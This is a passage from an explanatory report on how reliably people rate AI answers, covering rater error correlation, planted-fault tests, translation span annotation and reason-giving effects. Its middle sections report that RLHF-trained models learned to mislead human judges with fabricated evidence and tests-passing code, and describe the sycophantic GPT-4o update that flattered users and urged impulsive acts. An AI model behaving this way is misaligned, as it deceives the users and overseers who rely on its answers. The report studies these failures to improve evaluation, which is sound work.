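A developer can get rid of most false flags by acting only when two raters flag the same answer. If both raters have the rates in the example and their errors are independent, the chance that both flag a faulty answer is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the chance that both flag a sound one is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. They jointly flag 32 faulty answers and about 10 sound ones, so 77% of the joint flags are correct. However, requiring both flags raises the number of missed faults from 10 to 18. Acting when either rater flags an answer would miss only 2 faults but produce about 180 false flags.

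Raters' errors are often correlated, even if the raters never speak to each other, because some faults are hard for everyone to notice and some sound answers look wrong to everyone, such as those with a true but surprising statistic. If two raters each flag a proportion p of a set of answers, and the correlation between their decisions is r, then the proportion they both flag is p² + r × p(1 − p). Their decisions are independent at r = 0 and always agree at r = 1, where the second rater adds no information.

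| Rule | Faults caught (of 50) | Sound answers flagged (of 950) | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Both raters flag, r = 0 | 32 | 10 | 77% |
| Both raters flag, r = 0.5 | 36 | 52 | 41% |
| Either rater flags, r = 0 | 48 | 180 | 21% |
| Either rater flags, r = 0.5 | 44 | 138 | 24% |

With a correlation of 0.5, requiring two flags still reduces false flags, but it leaves over five times as many as there would be if the raters' errors were independent. If the developer acts on either flag, the correlation triples the number of missed faults, from 2 to 6. Hiring a second rater with a different background may therefore help more than hiring another one like the first, even if that rater's individual scores are no better.

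Developers can measure the correlation by comparing how often two raters flag the same answer with the product of their separate flagging rates. They need to do this separately for faulty and sound answers, because the results can differ. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports such a check on two detectors of AI-written text. Of 1.77 million human-written pages, both detectors wrongly flagged 5,278, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. On AI-written text, however, their misses had a correlation of 0.27 in one dataset and 0.18 in another. Checking only the human-written pages would have made the detectors seem independent.

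### Testing raters on known answers

The following procedure puts these measurements into practice.

1. Collect sound answers and have specialists verify them. Include some that are true but surprising, as Peh and colleagues recommend, so that raters cannot do well by flagging whatever looks odd.

2. Make a faulty twin of each answer by changing one thing, such as a dose or a citation. Chen and colleagues used pairs of this kind, in which the faulty recommendation broke exactly one requirement. Each rater should see only one twin. If the sound twin draws almost as many flags as the faulty one, raters are objecting to something other than the planted fault. It is safer to insert faults by hand or with a program than to ask a chatbot for them. When Peh and colleagues told a model to state a falsehood, it refused and sometimes explained why, which gave the plant away.

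3. Cover the faults that matter. Specialists should label each planted fault by severity and subject before any rater sees it. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a test of an AI system for checking scientific papers, in which the researchers spread 90 planted mistakes of four types across 15 papers. They also had people review the system's flags on published papers. That review shows what share of flags is correct, but it does not give a false-alarm rate, which requires knowing how many sound items the checker left alone.

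4. Add genuine mistakes, because planted ones may be easier or harder to spot. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), physicists looked for real errors in 174 of the 237 pieces of AI reasoning under study. This costs more specialist time than planting does, so a developer might use a smaller set to check whether raters do about as well on real faults as on planted ones.

5. Mix the test answers into ordinary work without marking them, and ask only whether each answer has a fault. Show raters a few examples of faults beforehand, since the students in Bruun's follow-up found more problems with examples than with a definition.

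6. Calculate hit rates for each severity and subject. Sound answers have no severity, so all the severities within a subject share one false-alarm rate. A rater who catches every fault has a hit rate of 1, which would make d′ infinite. A common correction adds half a hit to the count and one to the number of faults, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 0.95.

Estimating a rater's hit rate takes many planted faults. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) describes a check in which researchers hid eight known fallacies among the arguments that three annotators were judging. The annotators caught seven, seven and six. These scores are reassuring, but a person who catches seven out of eight could plausibly have a long-run hit rate from about 53% to 98%. Even with 100 faults and a hit rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 points either way. Few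 developers can test each rater on 100 faults for every combination of subject and severity. They can instead estimate each rater's overall hit rate and pool the raters to estimate rates by subject and severity. This requires many different faults, because testing fifty people on the same two invented citations would reveal little about how they handle a third.

Making half the test answers faulty saves money, but it can raise raters' hit and false-alarm rates above their levels in ordinary work. Raters who notice that faults have become common have good reason to flag more readily, since the first fraction in the formula for β falls from 19 to 1. Under the simple bell-curve model, d′ would stay the same, so it is safer to carry over from such a test than either rate.

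Several signs suggest that the test is failing. If raters catch most planted faults but specialists keep finding unflagged ones in ordinary answers, the planted faults are probably too easy or recognisable as planted. If flags on sound answers rise from week to week while d′ stays flat, raters have become more suspicious without getting better at spotting faults. A good overall hit rate can also hide a rater's weakness in one subject. Someone who catches 95% of arithmetic slips and 20% of medical errors will look competent on a test made up mostly of arithmetic.

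Sometimes the answer key is wrong. If several raters independently flag an answer labeled sound, specialists should recheck it before the flags are counted as false alarms. The annotators in the fallacy study confirmed only 67 of 72 arguments that an AI judge had passed as valid. Castillo and Hartson concluded that their students' 8 extra reports reflected real incidents that the tapes did not show, but left those reports out of the analysis because they could not confirm them.

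Finally, the developer should check that the form records what raters notice. The experts in *EduPanel* gave clearly lower agreement scores to the AI's planted errors than to its correct ratings, yet they rarely revised their own ratings of the videos. A developer who looked only at the revisions would have concluded that the experts noticed very little.

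## When raters miss a fault or reward it

The claim that nonexperts notice faults is weakest when a false answer is fluent, confident or flattering, because the reader may see no sign that anything is wrong.

### Confident wording hides errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how much tone alone affects raters. They had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, and used hidden instructions to make some answers authoritative and others cautious. Crowdworkers then marked whether each answer contained various kinds of error. Since a change of tone might also change how many mistakes the models made, the researchers checked 300 answers themselves. These are the results for factual errors, excluding answers in which the model refused the request.

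| Style of answer | Workers found an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers marked the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. Even if every error they marked was real, the workers caught at most 57% of the factual errors in the cautious answers and 9% of those in the authoritative ones. These limits are rough, because the researchers' percentages correspond to only about 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 authoritative ones. But even at the low end of its margin of error, the researchers' rate for authoritative answers is about 15%, nearly seven times the workers' 2.2%.

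Workers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60p for each pair of answers, and the median pay came to over £13 an hour. A typical worker therefore spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. The study measures what hurried raters miss, which may be more than they would miss with more time.

Confident answers also got higher overall scores. A separate group scored each answer's quality from 1 to 5, and those scores had a correlation of 0.68 with a third group's ratings of assertiveness. Hosking and colleagues point out that the influence could run either way, since a good answer may seem more assertive. In their earlier experiment with 900 answers, refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's score the most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect. A developer who trained on such scores would teach a model that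 declining to answer is worse than making something up.

That experiment also included answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored these below the answers beside them over 97% of the time. Raters also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the prompt. The raters correctly noticed that these answers were bad, but they seem to have marked faults the answers didn't have.

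### Training on approval

If raters trust convincing answers, training on their judgments could make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, using rewards designed to imitate human judgment. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

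For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, and they could see the passage and the model's argument. For the programs, 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. After the model was trained, the share of outputs people accepted rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share that were correct barely rose. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong output.

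| Task | Source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | General chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Two simple tests per problem | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The readers caught 59% and 53% of the wrong answers before training, and 35% and 30% afterwards. Effort didn't fall, since the readers used the full three minutes in both cases and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs.

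Before training, the question-answering model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which revealed the mistake. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and people found its made-up evidence more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. These tended to be simple and much like the ones used in training, so a wrong program could pass them all.

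In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) found serious problems with the training. The software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward model never saw the passages at all. The model could therefore still learn to sound right, with little chance of learning to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. With full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%.

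They corrected only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. Still, their work is good reason to doubt that ordinary RLHF misleads people as much as Wen and colleagues reported. It has less bearing on what the study shows about raters. Wherever the false arguments came from, experienced readers accepted most of them, and over 40% of the clumsier ones from before the training. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. In three minutes, a reader could look for a quotation that supported the argument but could hardly check whether the rest of the passage contradicted it.

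### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead. They add that this has already happened in commercial products through feedback from users, which they distinguish from feedback from annotators.

One such product was ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its answers were too focused on pleasing users. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

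OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought user feedback had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers, but it did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

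Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests that OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage. These users seemed to like it. However, some of the staff who try out each new model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

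OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's vague unease. It released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, it could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The testers had detected a real fault, but the closest they came to diagnosing it was complaining about tone. A policy of ignoring warnings without a clear explanation would have discarded OpenAI's best evidence. OpenAI did consider the warning, but gave it too little weight. It has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and let some users try new models early. In an earlier, shorter account,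 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

These testers, however, were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's written standards well and spent a lot of time with each model. OpenAI also doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine, so nobody outside the company can work out their false-alarm rate. The episode is a good argument for investigating an unexplained warning before a launch, but weaker evidence that such a warning should be enough to cancel the launch.

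The users in the A/B test were closer to nonexpert raters, and they approved of the faulty version. Recruiting more of them would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. Their feedback may have been accurate about what they enjoyed, but it was a mistake to treat it as evidence that the model was behaving well.

Later experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond one update. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers, in both hypothetical situations and live conversations, although such answers can distort people's judgment. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with an objective version and two sycophantic ones. Participants rated the objective version as the least respectful of the four. They were also more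 likely to lose confidence after talking to it than after talking to the ordinary one, though the evidence for this was less certain. Raters may therefore penalize a chatbot for giving them good reason to doubt themselves.

### Preferences formed on the spot

A rater who enjoys flattery has a preference, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many recorded ratings don't reflect a stable one. People may instead form a judgment from whatever they happen to notice.

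They looked for signs of this in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which the same person had given identical answers scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In 25 of these, they could see no plausible basis for a preference. For example, one person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14, the rater seemed to have switched between reasonable standards. One rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model once at 87 and once at 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. Four of the other five cases looked like confusion or inattention. Since the researchers picked these cases for being inconsistent, the proportions are weak evidence about feedback in general.

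They also used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts. Three pairs of prompts asked for essentially the same thing in different words. On these pairs, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points about 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

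Ghafouri and colleagues then split the raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. They report in their abstract that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by over 13 points. The details in their appendix support smaller numbers. In simulations with five raters per prompt, using only the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two. The 13 points is the difference between the two halves' average ratings, so removing the inconsistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that.

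Even 11.3% is probably higher than a developer would see with ordinary prompts. PluriHarms consists mostly of cases chosen because they are borderline, and a small change in who rates them can easily change the label from harmless to harmful.

The study's measure of consistency also has a problem. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as child harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. But some prompts within a theme are more harmful than others. Someone who gives every prompt about child harm the same high score will look more consistent than someone who weighs each prompt separately. The less consistent raters were also more lenient, which Ghafouri and colleagues treat as a bias that comes with unstable judgment. Some of those raters may instead have been more discerning. The researchers say that nobody yet knows whether removing or downweighting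 such raters produces better reward models.

Repeating items is a more direct test. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5–8% of their items twice, with at least 20 others in between, and offering an "unsure" option. This should reveal raters who answer more or less at random, but not a rater who always believes a confident answer, because that rater is consistent.

### When a nonexpert verdict is informative

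A verdict is most useful when the rater has relied on the answer and seen the result. Someone who runs a chatbot's code and gets an error, or follows its directions to the wrong station, needs no expertise to know that the answer failed. Where possible, developers should therefore ask people for a verdict after they have used an answer rather than as soon as they have read it.

Delayed feedback can help with flattery too, but the delay may be long. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which examined online discussions of ChatGPT, describes people who lost motivation and began to question their own work once they realised that their confidence rested on flattery. People who never realised this would not have posted about it. A developer also cannot wait for consequences if an answer could injure someone, and a patient who followed the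 ibuprofen advice might never connect it to a later rise in blood pressure.

Nonexperts can also give a useful verdict on a claim they can check, if they have enough time. Hosking's crowdworkers agreed closely on whether an answer refused a request, which anyone can see by reading it. They agreed less on factual errors, which take research. A developer could ask a rater to spend ten minutes finding out whether one cited trial exists, instead of three minutes looking for every kind of error in two answers. The developer should also keep some checks out of training. The Python students could test programs themselves, but testing protected them less once the model had trained on similar tests.

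Raters can check an answer more easily when they have a reliable one to compare it with. If they see the ibuprofen answer next to one they know specialists have verified, they only have to notice that the two disagree. They don't have this help with an ordinary pair of chatbot answers, because nobody has verified either one.

When a rater has none of these advantages, approval mostly shows that the answer was pleasant or convincing. A complaint is probably more informative, and OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But someone still has to check the answer, because people also complain about honest answers they didn't want to hear.

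## Asking raters to mark where the fault is

If a rater only flags the ibuprofen answer, a specialist has five paragraphs to check. If the rater also highlights the sentence about the trial, the specialist knows where to start, even if the rater can't say what is wrong with it. Marking a sentence requires more from a rater than a verdict but less than a diagnosis, so it might give a developer useful detail without relying on nonexperts' explanations.

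Much of the evidence comes from machine translation. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has people judge the output of competing systems, and researchers have argued for years about what to ask them to mark.

### Two ways of marking a translation

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained annotators highlight each faulty stretch of text, or span. They rate its severity, usually as minor or major, and give it a category such as mistranslation or grammar. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) notes that even the core version has 8 categories and 36 subcategories. The overall score comes from a formula rather than from the annotators, usually by deducting 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one.

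Error Span Annotation (ESA) drops MQM's categories. Raters mark the spans and their severity, then score the whole passage from 0 to 100 with their marks still visible. Both methods locate faults, but MQM also collects part of a diagnosis, while ESA collects an overall verdict. WMT now uses ESA. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 marked spans in that year's evaluation, none with a category.

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) introduced ESA in *Error Span Annotation* and compared it with MQM on English-to-German translations by 12 systems and one human. They hired 28 native German speakers, of whom eight bilingual people used ESA, ten translators repeated the work with ESA, and ten professionals with MQM experience used MQM. The benchmark was an earlier MQM annotation of the same texts by a separate team.

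Thirteen sets of translations make 78 pairs. ESA and MQM each agreed with the benchmark about which set was better in 74 of them (94.9%). The typical ESA rater took 34 seconds per passage, and the typical MQM annotator took 49 seconds. Kocmi and colleagues concluded that ESA is as good as MQM and doesn't need highly trained annotators.

The rankings are weaker evidence of how well raters find faults, because each system's score is an average over roughly 150 passages and many mistakes about individual passages cancel out. The benchmark team marked 3.37 errors per passage, compared with 0.45 and 1.00 in the two ESA runs and 0.53 for the MQM professionals. Even when any overlap counts as a match, ESA raters found only 29% of the benchmark's errors. The professionals found 32%, so their training made little difference.

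Kocmi and colleagues also report that ESA raters agreed better than MQM raters, both with each other and with their own earlier work when they repeated it two months later. The second result depends on the statistic used. The Pearson correlation between raters' original and repeated scores was higher for ESA (0.40 against 0.19), but Kendall's tau, which compares rank order, was higher for MQM (0.21 against 0.15). The comparison of agreement between raters is also uneven, because the two ESA runs were similar, while the two MQM runs used different interfaces and had very different numbers of errors.

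The most useful result for a developer comes from an attention check in which the researchers replaced part of some translations with random words, producing sentences such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." ESA raters gave the damaged version a lower score than the original 86% of the time, but they marked the damage only 56% of the time. Some of those lower scores may be due to chance, since people rarely give the same score twice. Still, many raters seem to have noticed the damage and lowered the score without marking anything. The MQM professionals, whose scores depended entirely on their marks, marked the damage 76% of the time. An unmarked answer is therefore weak evidence that the rater saw nothing wrong, especially if the form gives them another way to object.

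### Measuring whether two marks agree

Researchers usually compare marks with an F1 score, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for a perfect match. Suppose the ibuprofen answer contains the sentence "A 2019 trial in the Journal of Vascular Care found no interaction." Rater 1 marks all 12 words of the sentence. Rater 2 marks 4 of them, "Journal of Vascular Care", and 2 words in another paragraph, "completely harmless".

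They have 4 marked words in common. These are 4/6 of Rater 2's words and 4/12 of Rater 1's. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two shares:

F1 = 2 × 0.67 × 0.33 / (0.67 + 0.33) = 0.44.

Another version counts spans and accepts any overlap. Rater 1's only span overlaps one of Rater 2's two spans, so the shares are 1 and 0.5 and F1 rises to 0.67. A third version also requires the same category. If Rater 1 chose "false source" and Rater 2 chose "unclear", F1 falls to 0.

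The same marks can therefore score 0.67, 0.44 or 0. Counting words, or characters as most studies do, penalises raters for disagreeing about where a fault begins and ends, which may not matter to a developer. Accepting any overlap as a match is too generous to a rater who highlights everything, because that rater will match every mark anyone makes. None of these versions counts agreement on text that both raters left unmarked, so researchers have to measure that separately.

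### How much raters agree

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared separate rounds of MQM annotation of the same 2023 translations. The F1 between rounds was 0.51 when any overlap counted as a match and 0.43 when measured by character. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) found that even professional translators who regularly do this work disagree about where the errors are, with character F1 scores of 0.31 to 0.35. Those scores give half credit when two annotators marked the same text but disagreed on severity.

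Riley and colleagues then asked annotators to review existing marks. People reviewing their own work deleted only 10–11% of their marks but added 30–41% more. Much of the disagreement seems to come from annotators overlooking errors, and less from their marking things they later consider sound. When both sides of a comparison had been reviewed, agreement rose to between 0.36 and 0.39, which still leaves a lot of disagreement.

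Inconsistent marks may also make poor training data. *North Small Translate* (2026) reports that an error detector trained only on human labels barely beat the baseline, and gives inconsistency in the labels as a suspected cause.

The next table compares agreement on whether there is a fault, where it is and what type it is. It includes a study of crowd workers from *SNAC* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022). The rows use different measures, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

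| Raters | Measure | Is there a fault? | Same place | Same place and type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQM professionals repeating their own work (Kocmi and colleagues) | Share repeated | 62% | 29% | 19% |
| MQM annotators, 2023 data (Almaghout and colleagues) | F1 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.00–0.37 |
| ESA raters, 2025 data (Almaghout and colleagues) | F1 | 0.47 | 0.45 | No types |
| Crowd workers (Goyal and colleagues) | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.59–0.69 | Not reported | 0.10–0.69 |

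In the first row, agreement falls as the question becomes more specific. Some of the drop is inevitable, because marks can match in both place and type only if they match in place, and chance is much more likely to produce the same flag twice than marks on the same words.

The second row is an exception. Its 0.10 measures agreement on which passages had no errors at all. The passages were several paragraphs long, and annotators often disagreed about whether a small imperfection counted as an error. "Is anything wrong with this?" is a poor question about a long text, because a picky reader can nearly always say yes. Agreement was better on major errors (0.45) than on minor ones (0.33), so developers should ask about serious faults.

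### What crowd workers can mark

Goyal and colleagues studied AI-written summaries of books and films. The summaries often read like a list of events with no clear story. When three crowd workers rated the overall coherence of each summary from 1 to 5, their agreement was 0.19 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Workers also went through summaries a few sentences at a time, marking each fault and choosing its type. When the researchers reduced these marks to whether each part contained a fault, agreement rose to 0.59 for single sentences and 0.69 for segments of two to four sentences.

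Marking faults may not fully explain the greater agreement, because a yes or no is easier to agree on than a five-point rating, and the workers who marked faults had practised on two summaries and received feedback. But the study suggests that a developer can get more consistent judgments of a long output by splitting it up. The overall ratings were also slightly more closely related to the number of language errors, such as bad grammar, than to the number of coherence errors, although the workers were rating coherence.

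Agreement on type was 0.69 for characters who appear without an introduction, 0.30 for abrupt changes of scene and 0.10 for references to events the summary had never mentioned. The three researchers who served as experts scored 0.91 on the first type but only 0.25 on the last. The name is the obvious thing to highlight when a character isn't introduced, whereas readers differ over how much background they need. How clearly a fault is bounded seems to matter at least as much as the rater's expertise.

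In an earlier project, Scarecrow, ten crowd workers marked problem spans in each short paragraph of news text and labeled each span with one of ten types of problem. Language models wrote most of the text, and people wrote the rest. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, paid workers $40 to take a course and test, and accepted those who scored at least 90 out of 100. At least one other worker applied the same label to 61% of the words that anyone had labeled as straying from the prompt, but to only 12% of the words labeled as factual errors that a reader could look up in an encyclopedia.

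Dou and colleagues reported high agreement between workers, with alpha ranging from 0.71 to 0.99 depending on the type of fault. Goyal and colleagues explain that these figures did not allow for chance. Most words have no fault of any given type, so workers would agree on nearly all of them by chance. With a correction for this, and with three workers per paragraph instead of ten, the average alpha fell to 0.14.

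Dou and colleagues describe a single worker as precise but likely to miss errors. Their figures support the claim about missed errors better than the claim about precision. They compared each worker with the other nine and found that at least one other worker had given the same label to 88% of the words the worker marked as redundant, but to only 22% of those marked as encyclopedic errors. A mark made by only one worker may still be correct, because the other nine may not know the fact, but a majority vote would discard it.

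Agreement was much higher, at 78%, on which claims workers would need to look up. That label was by far the most common, so chance explains some of the agreement, but the result suggests that nonexperts are better asked what they would need to look up than what is false. A lay rater asked to mark false statements will probably not mark the invented trial. The same rater might well mark it as something to look up, and a specialist could then check it.

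These studies mostly measure agreement, and raters can agree on a mistake. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) checked whether marks were correct. Its crowd workers, who had passed a test that most applicants failed, marked errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and similar texts. AI models had written these texts from data the workers could see. Of 108 marks, 49 were correct, 4 were partly correct, 17 identified a real problem but gave it the wrong category, 31 were wrong and 7 were impossible to decide. Up to 70 marks (65%) pointed to a real problem, and about a quarter of those had the wrong category. Only one researcher checked each mark, but this is fairly direct evidence that raters can locate a problem correctly and still misdiagnose it.

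### Whether marking takes a specialist

Popov and colleagues tested ESA with bilingual Russian speakers who did not need a translation degree or experience. These raters marked 3.34 errors per passage, while WMT's raters marked 0.65 using nearly the same procedure. Professional translators using a more detailed method marked 4.66. Popov and colleagues conclude that choosing the right annotators may matter more than the method. Time may matter too, since their bilingual raters spent about two and a half minutes on each passage, compared with 34 seconds for WMT's raters.

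A later study, *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), suggests that more marks do not simply mean more false alarms. It compared several groups' marks on English-to-Russian translations with those of two professional linguists.

| Group | Marks that matched the linguists' | Linguists' marks found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third professional linguist | 44% | 47% | 0.46 |
| Bilingual raters, comparing two translations | 47% | 39% | 0.43 |
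| Bilingual raters, one translation at a time | 46% | 32% | 0.38 |
| WMT raters | 62% | 12% | 0.21 |

The bilingual raters had no formal translation training, but their marks were as likely as a linguist's to match those of other linguists. They missed somewhat more faults than the linguists did, particularly when they saw only one translation at a time. Showing raters two answers to the same question may therefore help them find faults, even if the developer only wants marks on one.

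This supports the claim that people can locate translation errors without specialist training if they take enough time. But these raters all read English at an advanced level and had the original text, so they could check the translation against it. A lay reader of the ibuprofen answer has nothing to compare it with.

### Faults that have no clear place

Raters cannot highlight text that is missing. If a chatbot leaves out the warning that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, every sentence in its answer may still be true. ESA has a tag for missing text, but raters use it inconsistently. In the 2025 data that Almaghout and colleagues analysed, the F1 was 0.20 for missing text and 0.45 for spans in general. Translation raters can find omissions by comparing the output with the original, but someone judging a chatbot has to know what the answer should have included.

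Faults that affect a whole argument are hard to mark for a different reason. In *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing*, Al Sikaiti and Kochmar (2026) had four people mark problems in the related work sections of research papers. For unclear connections between cited papers, the annotators' spans matched fairly well, with an F1 of 0.69, but their word-by-word agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.33. They seem to have found roughly the same region but disagreed about where the problem began and ended. These figures come from ten documents, so they are only a rough guide. Kasner and colleagues say that marking is also badly suited to judging a text's overall style.

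Readers sometimes notice a problem far from the error that caused it. Suppose the first paragraph of an answer misidentifies the user's blood-pressure drug, and the fourth gives advice that is right for the drug the user actually takes. A reader may notice the contradiction only in the fourth paragraph and highlight the sound advice. Scarecrow and SNaC both ask workers to mark the earlier text as well when two statements conflict. A specialist can then see both places, but the rater may not know which statement is wrong. Even with this instruction, agreement on inconsistencies in SNaC was only 0.13 among crowd workers and 0.18 among the experts.

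One mistake can also have several symptoms. In an example from Kocmi and colleagues, a system used the wrong German verb for "enter", which also made the auxiliary verb wrong. The rater marked both words, so a developer who counted marks would have recorded two faults instead of one.

### When to ask for a mark

Marks are most useful when an output is long, the fault is likely to be in a particular place, and someone will use the mark to check or repair the fault. Examples of such faults are an incorrect dose, a suspicious citation or a broken line of code. For a one-sentence answer, a mark adds almost nothing to a flag.

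A verdict alone is better when the developer wants to know which of two models people prefer, or whether an answer has the right tone. Collecting marks would make such a test slower, and replacing overall scores with a count of marks could make it less accurate. In the 2024 comparison, ESA raters' overall scores ranked the systems more accurately than a formula based on their marks.

If the developer does ask for marks, the form should keep the verdict separate and include options for "something is missing" and "I can't point to one place". Without those options, raters may highlight an arbitrary sentence or give up on reporting the fault. A specialist can categorize the fault later, since nonexperts often choose the wrong category and asking them for one might affect their verdict.

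One rater's marks usually miss many faults. As with flags, combining several raters' marks catches more faults but also adds false alarms, so it is worth having a second stage to check the marks. In *JuICE* (2026), a study of cultural and linguistic errors in chatbot answers, two native speakers marked each answer, and then each checked the other's marks. The researchers kept a mark only if every human checker agreed with it.

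That rule suits errors that any native speaker can recognise once someone points them out. It would work badly for the invented trial if the second rater found the citation convincing. When checking a claim takes outside knowledge, a developer should send it to someone who can look it up, even if only one rater marked it.

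## Asking for reasons without changing the verdict

A flag and a highlighted sentence show a specialist where to look, but not what bothered the rater. The obvious way to find out is to add a question to the form, but having to explain a verdict may change it. The developer could then lose a sound judgment and get only a doubtful explanation. If the question didn't affect the verdict, the worst outcome would be a useless comment.

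### Jams, courses and posters

The best-known evidence for this risk comes from *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991). In its first study, 49 college students tasted and rated five strawberry jams that trained experts had judged to range from good to bad. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and the other half explained in writing why they had chosen their university major. The ratings of students who wrote about their major had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' rankings, compared with 0.11 for students who explained their opinions of the jams, according to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*.

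With only five jams, small changes in a ranking can produce a gap of this size. The usual rank correlation is then 1 − Σd²/20, where d is the difference between the student's rank and the experts' rank for each jam. A student who agrees with the experts except for swapping their first and third choices scores 0.6, and one who instead swaps their first and fourth scores 0.1.

In the second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons, while others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than a control group's. The "experts" were students who had evaluated the courses.

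Wilson and Schooler think the two tasks did harm in different ways. They think evaluating every attribute made people's judgments more moderate, so the courses seemed more alike, while analysing reasons drew attention to the wrong criteria. *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) illustrates the second problem with someone who likes a Monet painting of a haystack. When asked why, the person finds it easiest to say that some of the colours are unpleasant and that haystacks are boring. These remarks have little to do with the person's first reaction, but they imply a lower opinion of the painting, which the person then adopts, at least for a while.

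The same could happen to a rater who feels uneasy about the ibuprofen answer. If asked for a reason, the rater might think only of "too long", decide that length is a trivial complaint, and withdraw a correct flag.

Nonexperts may be especially prone to this. In an earlier study that Wilson and colleagues describe, people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, and knowledgeable people did not. The knowledgeable people gave reasons that were more consistent with one another and more likely to match what they already thought.

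One objection to the jam study is that there is nothing wrong with disagreeing with experts. Wilson and colleagues accept this, and ran another study that did not depend on expert taste. They had 43 women rate five posters and then choose one to take home. Two posters showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three showed humorous animal pictures. About half the women first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster.

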